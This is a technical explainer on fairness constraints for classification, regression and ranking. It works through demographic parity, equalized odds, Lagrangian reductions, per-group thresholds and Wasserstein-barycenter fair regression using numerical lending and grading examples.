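# Fairness constraints for regression, AUC and ranking

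## Fairness constraints in yes/no classification

Group fairness concerns how a model treats groups of people who share a protected attribute, such as sex or race. To impose it, a developer chooses a quantity that can be measured for every group, such as the share of applicants the model approves, and trains the most accurate model that keeps this quantity nearly equal across groups. Computer scientists developed the standard definitions and training methods during the 2010s, mostly for classifiers that make yes/no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan or release a defendant.

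Many systems in use output scores or rankings instead of yes/no decisions. Credit bureaus score borrowers, courts' risk tools score defendants, hospital triage ranks patients, and search engines rank pages. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019) pointed out in *Fair Regression* that decision makers mostly work with estimates, such as a default risk or a predicted first-year grade average, and that practitioners often resist tools that make the decision for them, because such tools limit their autonomy. Whether fairness methods for yes/no classification extend to scores and rankings depends on why those methods work. They work mostly because a classifier's error and its unfairness are both averages over individual people.

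### The definitions on one table

A score is a real number that a model gives to each person, and a threshold is the cut-off that turns the score into a decision. Suppose a lender has 200 past applicants, 100 in group A and 100 in group B. The model gave each applicant one of four scores, and the scores are accurate in both groups. For example, 40% of the people with score 0.4 in each group repaid.

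| Score | A, repaid | A, defaulted | B, repaid | B, defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 48 | 12 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 36 |
| All | 60 | 40 | 35 | 65 |

Suppose the lender approves everyone who scores above 0.5. The 0-1 loss is 1 for each wrong decision and 0 for each right one, so its average is the error rate. The lender approves 16 people who default and refuses 31 who would have repaid, so it makes 47 errors in 200 decisions, or 23.5%. No other rule based on these scores makes fewer errors, because each decision under this rule matches the more likely outcome.

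Demographic parity (also called statistical parity) requires the same approval rate in every group. The lender violates it by approving 60% of A and 20% of B. Equal opportunity requires the same approval rate among people with a positive label, here those who repaid. This rate, called the true positive rate, is 48 out of 60 in A (80%) and 16 out of 35 in B (46%). Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, which are the approval rates among those who defaulted. The false positive rates are 30% in A and 6% in B.

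Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equalized odds and equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because they thought demographic parity had two flaws. A lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever repayment rates differ between groups. For example, a lender who knew who would repay would approve 60 people in A and 35 in B. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds and equal opportunity.

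However, they acknowledged a limit of their definitions. In one of their scenarios, a score relies on a proxy for group membership, such as the languages spoken at home. In another, it relies on wealth, which itself determines repayment and happens to differ between groups. The two scenarios can produce identical statistics for label, group and score, and then no criterion based only on those statistics can distinguish them.

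### Training as a constrained problem

All three definitions compare how often a model predicts yes in different subsets of the data. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, called limits of this kind rate constraints. They preferred a constraint to a penalty added to the loss because a constraint has an absolute meaning. "At least 80% recall in India" means the same thing however many other requirements the model has, whereas the weights on several penalties interact.

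For demographic parity the training problem is

$$\min_h \ \mathrm{err}(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \big|P(h=1 \mid \text{group } a) - P(h=1)\big| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every group } a,$$

where $h$ is the classifier and $\varepsilon$ is the slack, the violation that the developer will tolerate. The lender approves 40% of applicants overall, so each group sits 20 points away from the average. A solution always exists, since approving everybody satisfies the constraint exactly.

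The Lagrangian folds the constraints into the objective by putting a price on each violation. Splitting every absolute value into an "above average" and a "below average" constraint gives

$$L(h,\lambda) = \mathrm{err}(h) + \sum_k \lambda_k\,\big(\gamma_k(h) - \varepsilon\big),$$

where $\gamma_k(h)$ is the size of violation $k$ and $\lambda_k \ge 0$ is its price, or multiplier. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, treated this formula as the payoff of a game. One player picks the classifier and tries to make $L$ small. The other picks the prices, up to a fixed total, and tries to make it large. Their method reduces fair training to a series of ordinary training runs, each on reweighted data.

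The first player's move works as follows. Given the prices, the cost of refusing an applicant is 1 if the person repaid and 0 otherwise. The cost of approving is 1 if the person defaulted, plus a surcharge that depends only on the group:

$$\delta_a = \frac{\lambda_a}{p_a} - \sum_{a'} \lambda_{a'},$$

where $p_a$ is the group's share of the data and $\lambda_a$ is the price on being above average minus the price on being below it. In the first round all prices are equal, so they cancel and the player trains the usual accuracy-only model, which approves 60% of A and 20% of B.

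The second player then updates the penalty weights. It keeps a running total of each constraint's violation and sets the weights in proportion to the exponentials of those totals, so the weights on "A above average" and "B below average" rise. Suppose the net weights after some rounds are 0.2 for A and −0.2 for B. Each group makes up half the data, so approving someone in A adds 0.4 to that person's loss, and approving someone in B subtracts 0.4.

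These costs determine the weights on the training examples. For an applicant in A who repaid, refusing has a cost of 1 and approving has a cost of 0.4, so the example counts as a "yes" with weight 0.6. An applicant in A who defaulted counts as a "no" with weight 1.4. In B, the weights are 1.4 for those who repaid and 0.6 for those who defaulted. Any learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples can then be trained on them without fairness-specific code.

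With these weights and access to the group, the best classifier approves applicants in group A with scores above 0.7 and those in group B with scores above 0.3. At a score of 0.7 in group A, the expected loss from approving, 0.3 + 0.4, equals the expected loss from refusing. The ten B applicants at 0.3 are exactly at the threshold. If the classifier approves them, both groups have a 60% approval rate, so parity holds, and there are 57 errors (28.5%). If it refuses them, B's approval rate stays at 50% and there are 53 errors.

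With two equal groups, a slack of 0.02 permits approval rates of 60% and 56%. No fixed threshold approves 56% of B, because B's rate jumps from 50% to 60% as the threshold passes 0.3. The solution is a randomized predictor, which draws one of several functions at random for each prediction. Here it uses the stricter rule with probability 0.4 and the looser one with probability 0.6. Its expected number of errors is 55.4, an error rate of 27.7%. The two points of slack raise accuracy by 0.8 points, or 0.4 points per point of slack, which is exactly the sum of the two Lagrange multipliers.

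The algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues returns a mixture that averages the classifiers from every round. It stops when neither player could gain more than a small amount $\nu$ by changing its choice. To check this for the player that sets the Lagrange multipliers, the algorithm compares the current multipliers with the best possible reply, which either sets them all to zero or puts the whole allowed total $K$ on the worst violation. For demographic parity with $m$ groups, the algorithm needs at most $16K^2\log(2m+1)/\nu^2$ rounds.

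The error on new data comes close to the best achievable as the whole sample grows. The fairness guarantee for a group tightens only as that group grows. Its margin is typically proportional to one over the square root of the group's size, so it is about ten times wider for a group of 100 people than for a group of 10,000.

### Why averages make this work

The method works because the error rate and the fairness gap are both linear in the classifier's decisions. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) writes out both quantities. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of saying yes to person $x$, and $\eta(x)$ the true probability that the person's label is positive. The error rate is a constant plus the average over people of $f(x)\,(1-2\eta(x))$. The gap in approval rates is the average of $f(x)\,w(x)$,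 where $w(x)$ depends only on the person's group. Equal opportunity has the same form with a different $w$. Adding the gap, multiplied by a fixed weight, to the error rate gives a constant plus the average over people of $f(x)$ times a number that doesn't depend on anyone else's decision.

Linearity holds for mixtures as well. A 40/60 mixture of two classifiers has a 40/60 mixture of their errors and of their gaps, so the trade-offs open to randomized predictors form a convex set. The game then has an equilibrium, and the order in which the players move makes no difference. Without mixing there may be no equilibrium at all. Cotter and colleagues showed that for non-convex models such as neural networks, training with multipliers can swing between solutions forever. They also showed that a mixture of at most $m+1$ models is enough for $m$ constraints. (Since a rate jumps as people cross the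 threshold, gradient training also needs a surrogate loss, a smooth stand-in for it.)

A constraint must take its average over a subset that does not depend on the classifier. The approval rate among people who repaid meets this condition, because who repaid is fixed in the data. The repayment rate among people approved does not, because the denominator changes with the classifier's decisions, and calibration fails for the same reason. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to multiple classes by writing each constraint as a linear function of the groups' confusion matrices, which tabulate true labels against predicted ones.

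A drawback of randomization is that two identical applicants can get different answers. For two groups, Agarwal and colleagues proposed avoiding this by trying a grid of surcharges and keeping the best single classifier. Their test with four groups would have needed a three-dimensional grid for demographic parity and a six-dimensional one for equalized odds, and they judged that both would take too much computation.

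Their 2018 experiments used logistic regression and boosted decision trees on four data sets covering income, recidivism, bar exams and occupations. The methods they compared could mostly remove the disparity with little loss of accuracy, although the error rose noticeably on the Dutch census data. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, using a smooth penalty instead of the game. On 150,000 credit records, they cut the gap in true positive rates between borrowers under 25 and everyone else from 0.127 to 0.0015, and the cost-weighted error barely changed (0.0401 to 0.0399).

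"Positive" in the paper's data means serious delinquency, so the gap concerns which defaulters the model catches. By the paper's figures, only about 217 of those defaulters were under 25. With so few people, chance alone shifts a rate by around three points, which is reason to discount the last digits. Increasing the penalty further also widened the gap, which reached 0.489 at the strongest setting.

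### A separate threshold for each group

If the model may use group membership, the most accurate rule under statistical parity sets a separate score threshold for each group. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) proved this for bail decisions, where the score is the chance that a defendant commits a violent crime if released. With no fairness constraint, the best rule detains everyone above a single threshold. Under parity, whatever share of each group the rule detains, it does best by detaining the riskiest people in that group, which is the same as setting a threshold for the group. A harder version of this argument gives the same result for equal false positive rates.

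Zeng and colleagues gave the thresholds explicitly. Write $p_a$ for a group's share of the population. Under demographic parity the favoured group's threshold is $1/2 + t/(2p_a)$ and the other group's is $1/2 - t/(2p_a)$, each with its own $p_a$, where $t$ is the smallest shift that brings the gap within the slack. For equal opportunity the thresholds are $q_a/(2q_a - t)$ and $q_a/(2q_a + t)$, where $q_a$ is the share of the population that belongs to the group and has a positive label. The lender's table then gives these rules, with no slack:

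| Rule | Threshold, A | Threshold, B | Approved, A | Approved, B | Errors in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.50 | 0.50 | 60 | 20 | 47 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.67 | 0.35 | 60 | 50 | 53 |
| Demographic parity | 0.75 | 0.25 | 60 | 60 | 57 |

Approvals in A never change. The added errors come from lending to 30 or 40 more people in B, and of the 40, 15 repay and 25 default. The expected errors per person rise as lending expands, because each B applicant with a 0.4 chance of repaying adds 0.2 and each one with a 0.3 chance adds 0.4. Zeng and colleagues proved that, in general, removing the last bit of disparity always adds the most errors.

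Equalized odds is harder to satisfy, because one threshold per group may not be enough to match both the true positive and false positive rates. Hardt and colleagues explained that equal opportunity needs only a fixed threshold for each group, while equalized odds may need randomized thresholds. In the table, the best randomized rule keeps the equal opportunity thresholds, which give false positive rates of 30% in A and 34% in B. To raise A's rate to 34%, it ignores the scores of one in thirteen A applicants, chosen at random, and approves each of them with probability 0.8. This adds about 1.5 errors in A and benefits no one in B.

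Researchers disagree about whether separate thresholds are fair. Under either constrained rule in the table, the lender approves a B applicant with a 0.4 score and refuses an A applicant with the same score, who is just as likely to repay. Corbett-Davies and colleagues stressed that a single threshold holds everyone to the same standard, and that dropping it in bail decisions reduces public safety. Hardt and colleagues thought the decision maker should bear the burden when the model predicts badly for one group, which gives the decision maker a reason to collect better data. Optimisation cannot settle this disagreement about who should bear the uncertainty.

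*The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) showed that when the model may not use group membership, the threshold varies with the estimated probability that a person belongs to the group. In the form that Song and colleagues use, with the values from the demographic parity row, an applicant whose record suggests a 90% chance of being in A would face a threshold of 0.7, and one whose record suggests a 10% chance would face 0.3. A member of B whose record resembles those of A therefore faces a higher threshold.

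Thresholds, unlike constrained training, let a developer change the slack later without retraining. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, note that this flexibility often comes with a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness, and propose training the model's features so that changing the threshold later harms this trade-off less.

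These constraints equalise decisions at only one pair of thresholds. The lender's scores stay as unequal as before, with 60% of A at 0.8 against 20% of B, and a loan product with a different threshold would open a new gap. Parity for the scores themselves would require equal shares of A and B above every possible threshold. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu adopted that definition for regression, which replaces a handful of constraints with infinitely many. The loss also changes, because squared error is still an average over people but no longer an average of right and wrong answers.

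Ranking differs even more from yes/no classification because it compares items with one another. The chance that someone who repaid outscores someone who defaulted is an average over pairs of people, and a page's place in a list of search results depends on every other page in the list. The reductions approach needed a cost for each person's decision that didn't depend on anyone else's. Methods for losses or constraints that aren't averages of yes/no outcomes need a substitute for that cost.

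## Squared loss: what parity means for a predicted number

Regression models predict a number, such as a student's first-year grade average or a town's rate of violent crime. Developers usually train them to minimise squared loss, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. Parity is harder to define for these predictions than for yes/no decisions. Two groups with the same approval rate have the same distribution of decisions, but two groups with the same average prediction can have very different distributions of predictions.

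Suppose a model predicts college grades on a scale from 0 to 1. It predicts 0.5 for everyone in group A. In group B, it predicts 0.2 for half the students and 0.8 for the other half. Of three common fairness requirements, this model meets the first, fails the second, and may or may not meet the third.

Mean parity requires the same average prediction in every group. The model meets it exactly, since both averages are 0.5.

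Full demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group, and this model is far from satisfying it. A college that gives scholarships to everyone with a prediction of at least 0.7 would select nobody from A and half of B. With a threshold of 0.3, it would select all of A and half of B.

Bounded group loss requires the average loss within each group to stay below a set level, so it depends on students' actual grades too. If every prediction is right, the loss is zero in both groups and the model passes, even though the scholarship rates are still zero and one half. But suppose half of A also earned 0.2 and half earned 0.8, and the model's features did not distinguish them. Every prediction in A is then off by 0.3, so the average squared error is 0.09 in A and zero in B, and the model fails at any level below 0.09.

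Papers sometimes conflate the first two definitions. *Constrained Reweighting of Distributions* (2023) lists "demographic parity" and "demographic parity in expectation" separately, yet describes both as independence between the prediction and the protected attribute. Equal averages do not imply independence, as groups A and B show.

### Constraints on averages

Early work on fair regression mostly constrained averages. In *Fair Regression*, Agarwal and colleagues describe several methods from 2013 to 2018 that impose a few such conditions, typically zero correlation between the prediction and the protected attribute. With two groups, the covariance equals $p(1-p)$ times the difference in average predictions, where $p$ is one group's share of the data. Zero correlation is therefore equivalent to mean parity, and the model above satisfies it.

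Matching variances as well as means would detect the difference between A and B, but not the difference between B and a group C, where the model predicts 0 for 18% of students, 1 for another 18% and 0.5 for the rest. B and C have the same mean (0.5) and the same variance (0.09). Their third moments also match, because both distributions are symmetric around 0.5. Yet at a threshold of 0.7, the college selects 50% of B and 18% of C.

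Constraints on averages have returned in work on neural networks. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar, 2026) adds a "fairness layer" after a network's output. The layer takes a batch of raw predictions and returns the closest batch, usually in squared distance, whose group averages differ by no more than a set tolerance. With one protected attribute and no other limits, it lowers all predictions in one group by a fixed amount and raises all those in the other by a fixed amount, with the smaller group's predictions moving further. The network trains through this layer, which blocks the part of each update that would push the averages apart.

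The layer had a lower test loss than all three alternatives on 22 to 27 of 32 synthetic regression data sets, depending on the batch sizes. The alternatives were sliding the predictions only after training and two versions of a penalty in the loss. Models trained with the penalties often broke the constraint. With large batches, seven of the eleven violations reached seven times the tolerance and four exceeded fifteen times the tolerance.

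The guarantee covers only the means. The layer would leave the predictions for A and B unchanged, because their means already match. Troxell and colleagues left out constraints on selection rates because the share of people above a threshold is neither convex nor differentiable in the predictions.

It also applies to a batch, so a person's prediction depends on who else is in that batch. If the mix of groups varies between batches, the overall gap can exceed the tolerance. By their bound, with two groups of equal size overall and predictions between 0 and 1, batches whose group shares differ from the overall shares by five percentage points could widen the gap by as much as 0.2. For batches too small to balance, they carry a running penalty weight from one batch to the next, but the guarantee then holds only in the long run.

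### Parity at every threshold

Agarwal and colleagues constrained the whole distribution. With outcomes and predictions between 0 and 1, they required

$$\big|P[f(X)\ge z \mid A=a] - P[f(X)\ge z]\big| \le \varepsilon_a \quad \text{for every group } a \text{ and every } z\in[0,1].$$

The left side is the gap between group $a$'s selection rate and the overall selection rate at threshold $z$. The largest gap over all $z$ is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance between the two distributions. A slack of $\varepsilon_a$ therefore limits the gap at every threshold, including any chosen after training.

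There is one constraint for every real number $z$, hence infinitely many for each group. Mean parity compresses them into a single number, and the compression loses the information that matters. The average of a prediction equals the area under its curve of selection rates:

$$E[f(X)] = \int_0^1 P[f(X)\ge z]\,dz.$$

In the example, A's selection rate is 50 points above B's for thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5, and 50 points below it between 0.5 and 0.8. These gaps cancel under mean parity, which limits only the sum of the signed gaps across thresholds. Full parity limits the gap at every threshold.

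The gap a slack permits between groups depends on which distance the slack limits. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) defines the KS distance between one group and the other, and *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (2026) uses the same measure in experiments that replace squared loss with quantile, Poisson and robust losses. With two groups of equal size, that distance is twice each group's distance from the overall population, so a slack of 0.02 on the latter distance permits a gap of 4 percentage points between the groups.

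A slack of four percentage points is small when the threshold selects half the population, but when it selects 3%, the same slack allows selection rates of 5% for one group and 1% for another. The lower rate is then only 20% of the higher one. Under the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines, every group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate.

The KS distance also doesn't measure how far apart the predictions are. A model that predicts 0.500 for all of A and 0.501 for all of B has the largest possible KS distance, 1.

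### Turning the number into yes/no questions

*Fair Regression* adapts the reductions approach to regression by replacing each prediction with a series of questions of the form "is the prediction at least $z$?"

The first step is to reduce parity to a finite number of constraints by rounding every prediction down to a grid of $N$ evenly spaced thresholds, $z = 1/N, 2/N, \dots, 1$. The selection rate of the rounded predictions can change only at grid points, so parity at those $N$ thresholds gives parity at every threshold.

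Rounding must not change the loss much. Agarwal and colleagues assumed that the loss is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it never changes faster than its inputs:

$$|\ell(y,u)-\ell(y',u')| \le |y-y'| + |u-u'|.$$

Squared loss here is $\ell(y,u) = (y-u)^2/2$. The magnitude of its slope in either argument is $|y-u|$, which is at most 1 when outcomes and predictions both lie between 0 and 1. With unbounded outcomes, the slope has no limit and this bound fails. When the bound holds, rounding both the outcome and the prediction changes the loss by at most $\alpha = 1/N$.

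The second step is to write the loss as a sum over the questions. Start with the loss of the lowest possible prediction, then add the change in loss at each grid point that the prediction passes:

$$\ell_\alpha(y,u) = \ell\big(y,\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\big) + \sum_{z}\Big[\ell\big(y,z+\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\big)-\ell\big(y,z-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\big)\Big]\,\mathbf{1}\{u\ge z\}.$$

The sum telescopes because each intermediate loss appears once with a plus and once with a minus, leaving only the loss at the prediction (the offset $\alpha/2$ puts it in the middle of its grid cell). For squared loss, the bracket equals $\alpha(z-y)$, apart from a small correction at $z=1$. Up to the factor $\alpha$, answering "yes, at least $z$" therefore adds $z-y$ to the loss, which lowers the loss when $z$ is below the true outcome $y$ and raises it when $z$ is above.

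For example, take a grid with ten thresholds and a student whose grade is 0.5. A prediction of 0.8 means yes to the first eight questions, whose costs run from −0.4 to 0.3 and sum to −0.4. Multiplying this sum by 0.1 and adding the starting loss of 0.10125 gives 0.06125, which is exactly the loss of a prediction of 0.85. The loss of the unrounded 0.8 is 0.045, so rounding changes the loss by about 0.016, which is within the limit of 0.1.

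The third step combines the questions into one classification task. The threshold $z$ becomes an extra input, so each student becomes $N$ examples, one per question. The classifier answers yes when $f(x)\ge z$ for a single regression model $f$, so its answers are consistent. For example, a yes at 0.6 implies a yes at 0.5.

Parity at each threshold is now an ordinary rate constraint, so the two-player game from yes/no classification applies. The second player sets a multiplier for each group at each threshold, which adds a penalty to the loss for predicting yes for that group there. Suppose the penalty for group A at $z=0.4$ has reached 0.15. The loss for predicting yes for the student with a grade of 0.5 then rises from −0.1 to 0.05, so the example changes from a "yes" with weight 0.1 to a "no" with weight 0.05.

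The same view explains the limits of the fairness layer. Mean parity is a single constraint, so it adds the same penalty at every threshold. A constant penalty of 0.1 lowers every training target in the group by about 0.1, so a grade of 0.5 becomes a target of about 0.4. Only penalties that vary with the threshold can change the shape of a group's predictions.

### What the reduction guarantees and how it performed

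The solution to the discretised problem has a loss at most $1/N$ higher than that of the best model satisfying the original constraints, and it satisfies those constraints at every threshold. With enough rounds and a grid that grows with the data, its loss on new data also approaches the best achievable. As in classification, the parity guarantee tightens only as the sample from each group grows.

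The bound on the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of constraints, so with two groups, going from one threshold to 40 increases it only about threefold. The bound on the loss is loose. With 40 thresholds, it allows an excess of 0.025, which is the loss of a model that misses every grade by 0.22.

The data grow much faster than the number of rounds. The Adult data set, used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, has 48,842 people. Training on half of them with 40 thresholds would give the classifier almost a million examples. Agarwal and colleagues therefore ran this version only on data sets of about 2,000 people or communities.

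They also proposed a shortcut that keeps one example per person. It adds up the adjusted costs for each possible prediction, uses the prediction with the lowest total as the person's new training target, and fits an ordinary least-squares model to the new targets. On 1,000 law students, a linear least-squares fit took 3.5 seconds, compared with 18.9 seconds for the classifier. The shortcut is a heuristic because squared distance from the target only roughly approximates the added cost of a different prediction. The theorems do not cover it because they assume exact solutions.

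The 2019 experiments used logistic loss to predict income on the Adult data set, and squared loss to predict grades for 20,649 law students and violent crime in 1,994 US communities. For each data set, the method produced a curve of loss against the largest parity gap at any threshold. The gap fell substantially with little effect on the loss, except on the crime data, where reducing the gap raised the loss more.

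For both squared-loss tasks the curves were better than the 2016 method of Johnson, Foster and Stine, which finds the best linear model with zero correlation between prediction and group. On Adult, however, the older reduction for yes/no classification did slightly better, even though it enforces parity at only one threshold. Agarwal and colleagues attributed this to their shortcuts being weak.

Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2024), in *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing*, called this reduction the apparent gold standard among methods that build parity into training, but pointed out that its theory does not guarantee efficiency. The bound on the number of rounds usually grows with the square of the number of examples. They reran the 2019 code on the law school and crime data, ten times at each of five levels of slack, which took 13.5 hours on a laptop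 processor. Their method, which adjusts a trained model's outputs using data on people whose outcomes are unknown, matched or beat the reduction, even when the reduction also had those people's outcomes.

Differences at the strict end of such curves are hard to measure. Chzhen and colleagues tested on about 400 communities in the crime data. Even if the two groups were equal in size, chance alone could shift a group's measured selection rate by up to ten percentage points at some threshold, by a standard bound at 95% confidence. Slacks of 0.004 and below are far smaller.

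*Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020) tests a method based on the closed-form optimum and gives an example of the accuracy lost to parity. On NLSY, data from a long-running US survey of young people, the most accurate of the competing fairness methods with a linear model had a mean squared error of 0.156 and a KS distance of 0.50 between the groups' predictions. The new method had a KS distance of 0.09 and an error of 0.203, which is 30% higher.

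### Parity only where decisions happen

A loss of accuracy that large is one reason to ask for less than full parity. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* that full parity distorts predictions in ranges that nobody uses for decisions. UK and EU rules on pay reporting, for instance, concentrate on the median and the quartiles. Charpentier and colleagues therefore impose parity only at chosen thresholds or quantiles. If they constrain every point of the prediction grid, the result is full parity.

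Their predictions also lie on a grid of $K$ points, which increases the squared error by an amount at most proportional to $1/K$. A finer grid needs more data, because the bound on the parity violation contains a term $K^2/N$, where $N$ is here the number of people used to adjust the model. They suggest setting $K$ to the cube root of $N$, which gives 10 points for 1,000 people and 100 points for a million.

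Adding thresholds raised the error and shrank the gap between the distributions on both the synthetic data and the crime data. Charpentier and colleagues warn that badly chosen thresholds can hide disparities elsewhere. For example, the college's model would pass a test at 0.9, where it selects nobody from either group, but lowering the threshold to 0.7 would bring back the gap of one half. Local constraints suit thresholds set by law or contract. If users can change the threshold, the protection disappears when they do.

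### Bounded group loss

Bounded group loss avoids the grid altogether. The problem is to minimise the overall loss subject to

$$E[\ell(Y,f(X)) \mid A=a] \le \zeta_a \quad \text{for every group } a.$$

The constraint averages the same loss as the objective, so the two combine into one weighted loss. If group $a$ has multiplier $\lambda_a$ and makes up a share $p_a$ of the data, each of its examples gets weight $1+\lambda_a/p_a$. For two equal groups with a multiplier of 0.5 on A and 0 on B, A's examples get weight 2 and B's get weight 1. Any regression method that accepts weights can do this without new targets or extra examples. The bound on the number of rounds is also about 18 times lower than for full parity with two groups and 40 thresholds, at the same precision and cap on the multipliers.

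Because the constraint is a ceiling on loss, a well-served group does not have to get worse. Suppose the average loss is 0.02 in B and 0.10 in A, and no available model can bring A below 0.08. Requiring equal losses would raise B's loss to at least 0.08. B already meets a ceiling of 0.08, and minimising the overall loss then keeps B's loss as low as the model allows.

Extra weight on A can still make predictions worse for B if one simple model has to serve both groups and cannot use group membership. The constraint allows B's loss to rise as far as the ceiling. A more flexible model reduces this conflict.

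Giving everyone the same prediction always achieves parity, but bounded group loss can be impossible to satisfy. In this case, no choice of weights can bring A's loss below 0.08, and if the limit is set lower than that, the algorithm returns no solution. Agarwal and colleagues take this to mean that the developer needs more data on the group, or features that predict better for its members. It could equally mean that the group's outcomes are harder to predict from anything the developer could collect, and the algorithm's output does not show which cause applies. The paper's experiments covered only parity, so it supports bounded group loss only with theory.

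## The best fair prediction under squared loss and its price

When a model may use group membership, one formula gives the best predictor under squared loss that satisfies full demographic parity, and another gives the error the constraint adds. Finding this predictor therefore doesn't require a two-player game or a grid of thresholds. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* and *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet) independently derived both formulas in 2020.

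The starting point is the best unconstrained prediction $f^*(x,s)$, which is the average outcome among people with features $x$ in group $s$. Let $F_s(t)$ be the share of group $s$ whose prediction is at most $t$, so that $F_s$ gives a person's rank within the group, from 0 to 1. The quantile function $Q_s(u)$ works in the other direction and gives the prediction at rank $u$. For example, $Q_s(0.5)$ is the group's median. If $p_s$ is the group's share of the population, the best predictor under demographic parity is

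$$g^*(x,s) = \sum_{s'} p_{s'}\, Q_{s'}\big(F_s(f^*(x,s))\big).$$

The best fair prediction for a person is the average of the predictions at their within-group rank in every group, weighted by group size. People at the same rank in different groups get the same prediction, so the distribution of predictions is the same in every group.

The formula for the added error uses the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far values have to move to turn one distribution into another. In one dimension its square is the average squared gap between the two quantile functions:

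$$W_2^2(\mu,\nu) = \int_0^1 \big(Q_\mu(u)-Q_\nu(u)\big)^2\,du.$$

Let $\mu_s$ be the distribution of $f^*$ in group $s$, and $\nu^*$ the distribution of the best fair predictions, which is the same in every group. Parity adds exactly $\sum_s p_s W_2^2(\mu_s,\nu^*)$ to the mean squared error. $\nu^*$ minimizes this sum, so it is called the Wasserstein barycenter of the $\mu_s$. With two groups, the sum simplifies to $p_1p_2\,W_2^2(\mu_1,\mu_2)$.

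### A worked example

Suppose the best predictions of a test score are normally distributed with standard deviation 10 in both groups, with mean 50 in group A and mean 60 in group B. At every rank within the groups, B's prediction is ten points higher than A's.

If the groups are equal in size, every prediction in A rises by 5 and every prediction in B falls by 5. Both medians move to 55, and the mean squared error rises by 25. Predicting 55 for everyone would also satisfy parity, but it would raise the error by 125.

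If A makes up 20% of the population and B 80%, the common median is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 60 = 58. Predictions in A rise by 8 and those in B fall by 2, so the error rises by 0.2 × 64 + 0.8 × 4 = 16. This total is lower than with equal groups, but A bears 12.8 of the 16. With two groups, each group's share of the added error equals the other group's share of the population, so a small minority bears most of it.

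The formula keeps the order of people within each group, but it gives different predictions to people in different groups who have the same expected outcome. With the 20/80 split, a prediction of 60 becomes 68 for a member of A and 58 for a member of B. The dispute over using separate thresholds for each group in classification therefore also arises in regression.

*Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* interprets $f^*$ as the current market salary, which may be discriminatory. If it is, the added error partly measures distance from a biased market, so a higher error isn't necessarily worse.

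Differences in spread add to the price. If B's standard deviation were 20 instead of 10, the squared distance between the groups would be 10² from the difference in means plus 10² from the difference in standard deviations. With groups of equal size, the price would double to 50, while the price of mean parity would still be 25.

### Why the formula is optimal

The proof first splits the mean squared error of any predictor $g$ into the error of $f^*$, which is due to noise, and the average of $(f^*-g)^2$. The first term doesn't depend on $g$, so the best fair predictor is the one that minimizes the second.

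A fair predictor's outputs have the same distribution $\nu$ in every group. Within group $s$, it changes the distribution of predictions from $\mu_s$ to $\nu$, so the average squared change in prediction is at least $W_2^2(\mu_s,\nu)$. This gives a lower bound on how much the fairness constraint increases the squared loss.

Matching ranks achieves the bound. If two people with original predictions $x<x'$ are to receive new values $y<y'$, giving the lower value to the person with the higher prediction increases the total squared change by $2(x'-x)(y'-y)>0$. The assignment with the smallest total squared change therefore never reverses anyone's order.

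It remains to choose $\nu$. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* has a short derivation of this step. With matched ranks, the price is an average over ranks $u$ of

$$\sum_s p_s\,\big(Q_s(u)-q(u)\big)^2,$$

where $q(u)$ is the common prediction at rank $u$. Each rank is a separate problem, whose solution is the weighted mean of the $Q_s(u)$. These means rise with $u$, so together they form a valid quantile function. In constrained classification the problem splits into one decision per person, whereas here it splits into one decision per rank. A person's fair prediction therefore depends on everyone else's predictions, through the ranks.

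The theorem assumes that no positive fraction of a group shares the same prediction, because ties make ranks ambiguous. The college example from the previous section breaks this assumption. Everyone in A has a prediction of 0.5, while half of B has 0.2 and half has 0.8. If those predictions are the best possible and the groups are equal in size, the barycenter puts half of the students at 0.35 and half at 0.65. The college would have to choose at random which students in A get the higher number. Every prediction moves by 0.15, so the price is 0.15² = 0.0225.

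### Estimating it by sorting

The estimator in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* adjusts a model already trained on labelled data. The adjustment needs only unlabelled data, because the group shares, ranks and quantiles it uses depend on people's features and groups but not on their outcomes.

The procedure splits each group's unlabelled sample in half and runs the model on both halves. It adds a tiny random number to each prediction to break ties, then sorts each half. For a new person, it finds where their prediction ranks in the first half of their own group's sample. It takes the value at the same relative position in the second half of every group's sample and averages these values, weighted by group size. For example, someone at position 400 of 500 in their own group gets the weighted average of the values four fifths of the way up each group's second half. After the initial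 sort, each prediction takes only a search in a sorted list.

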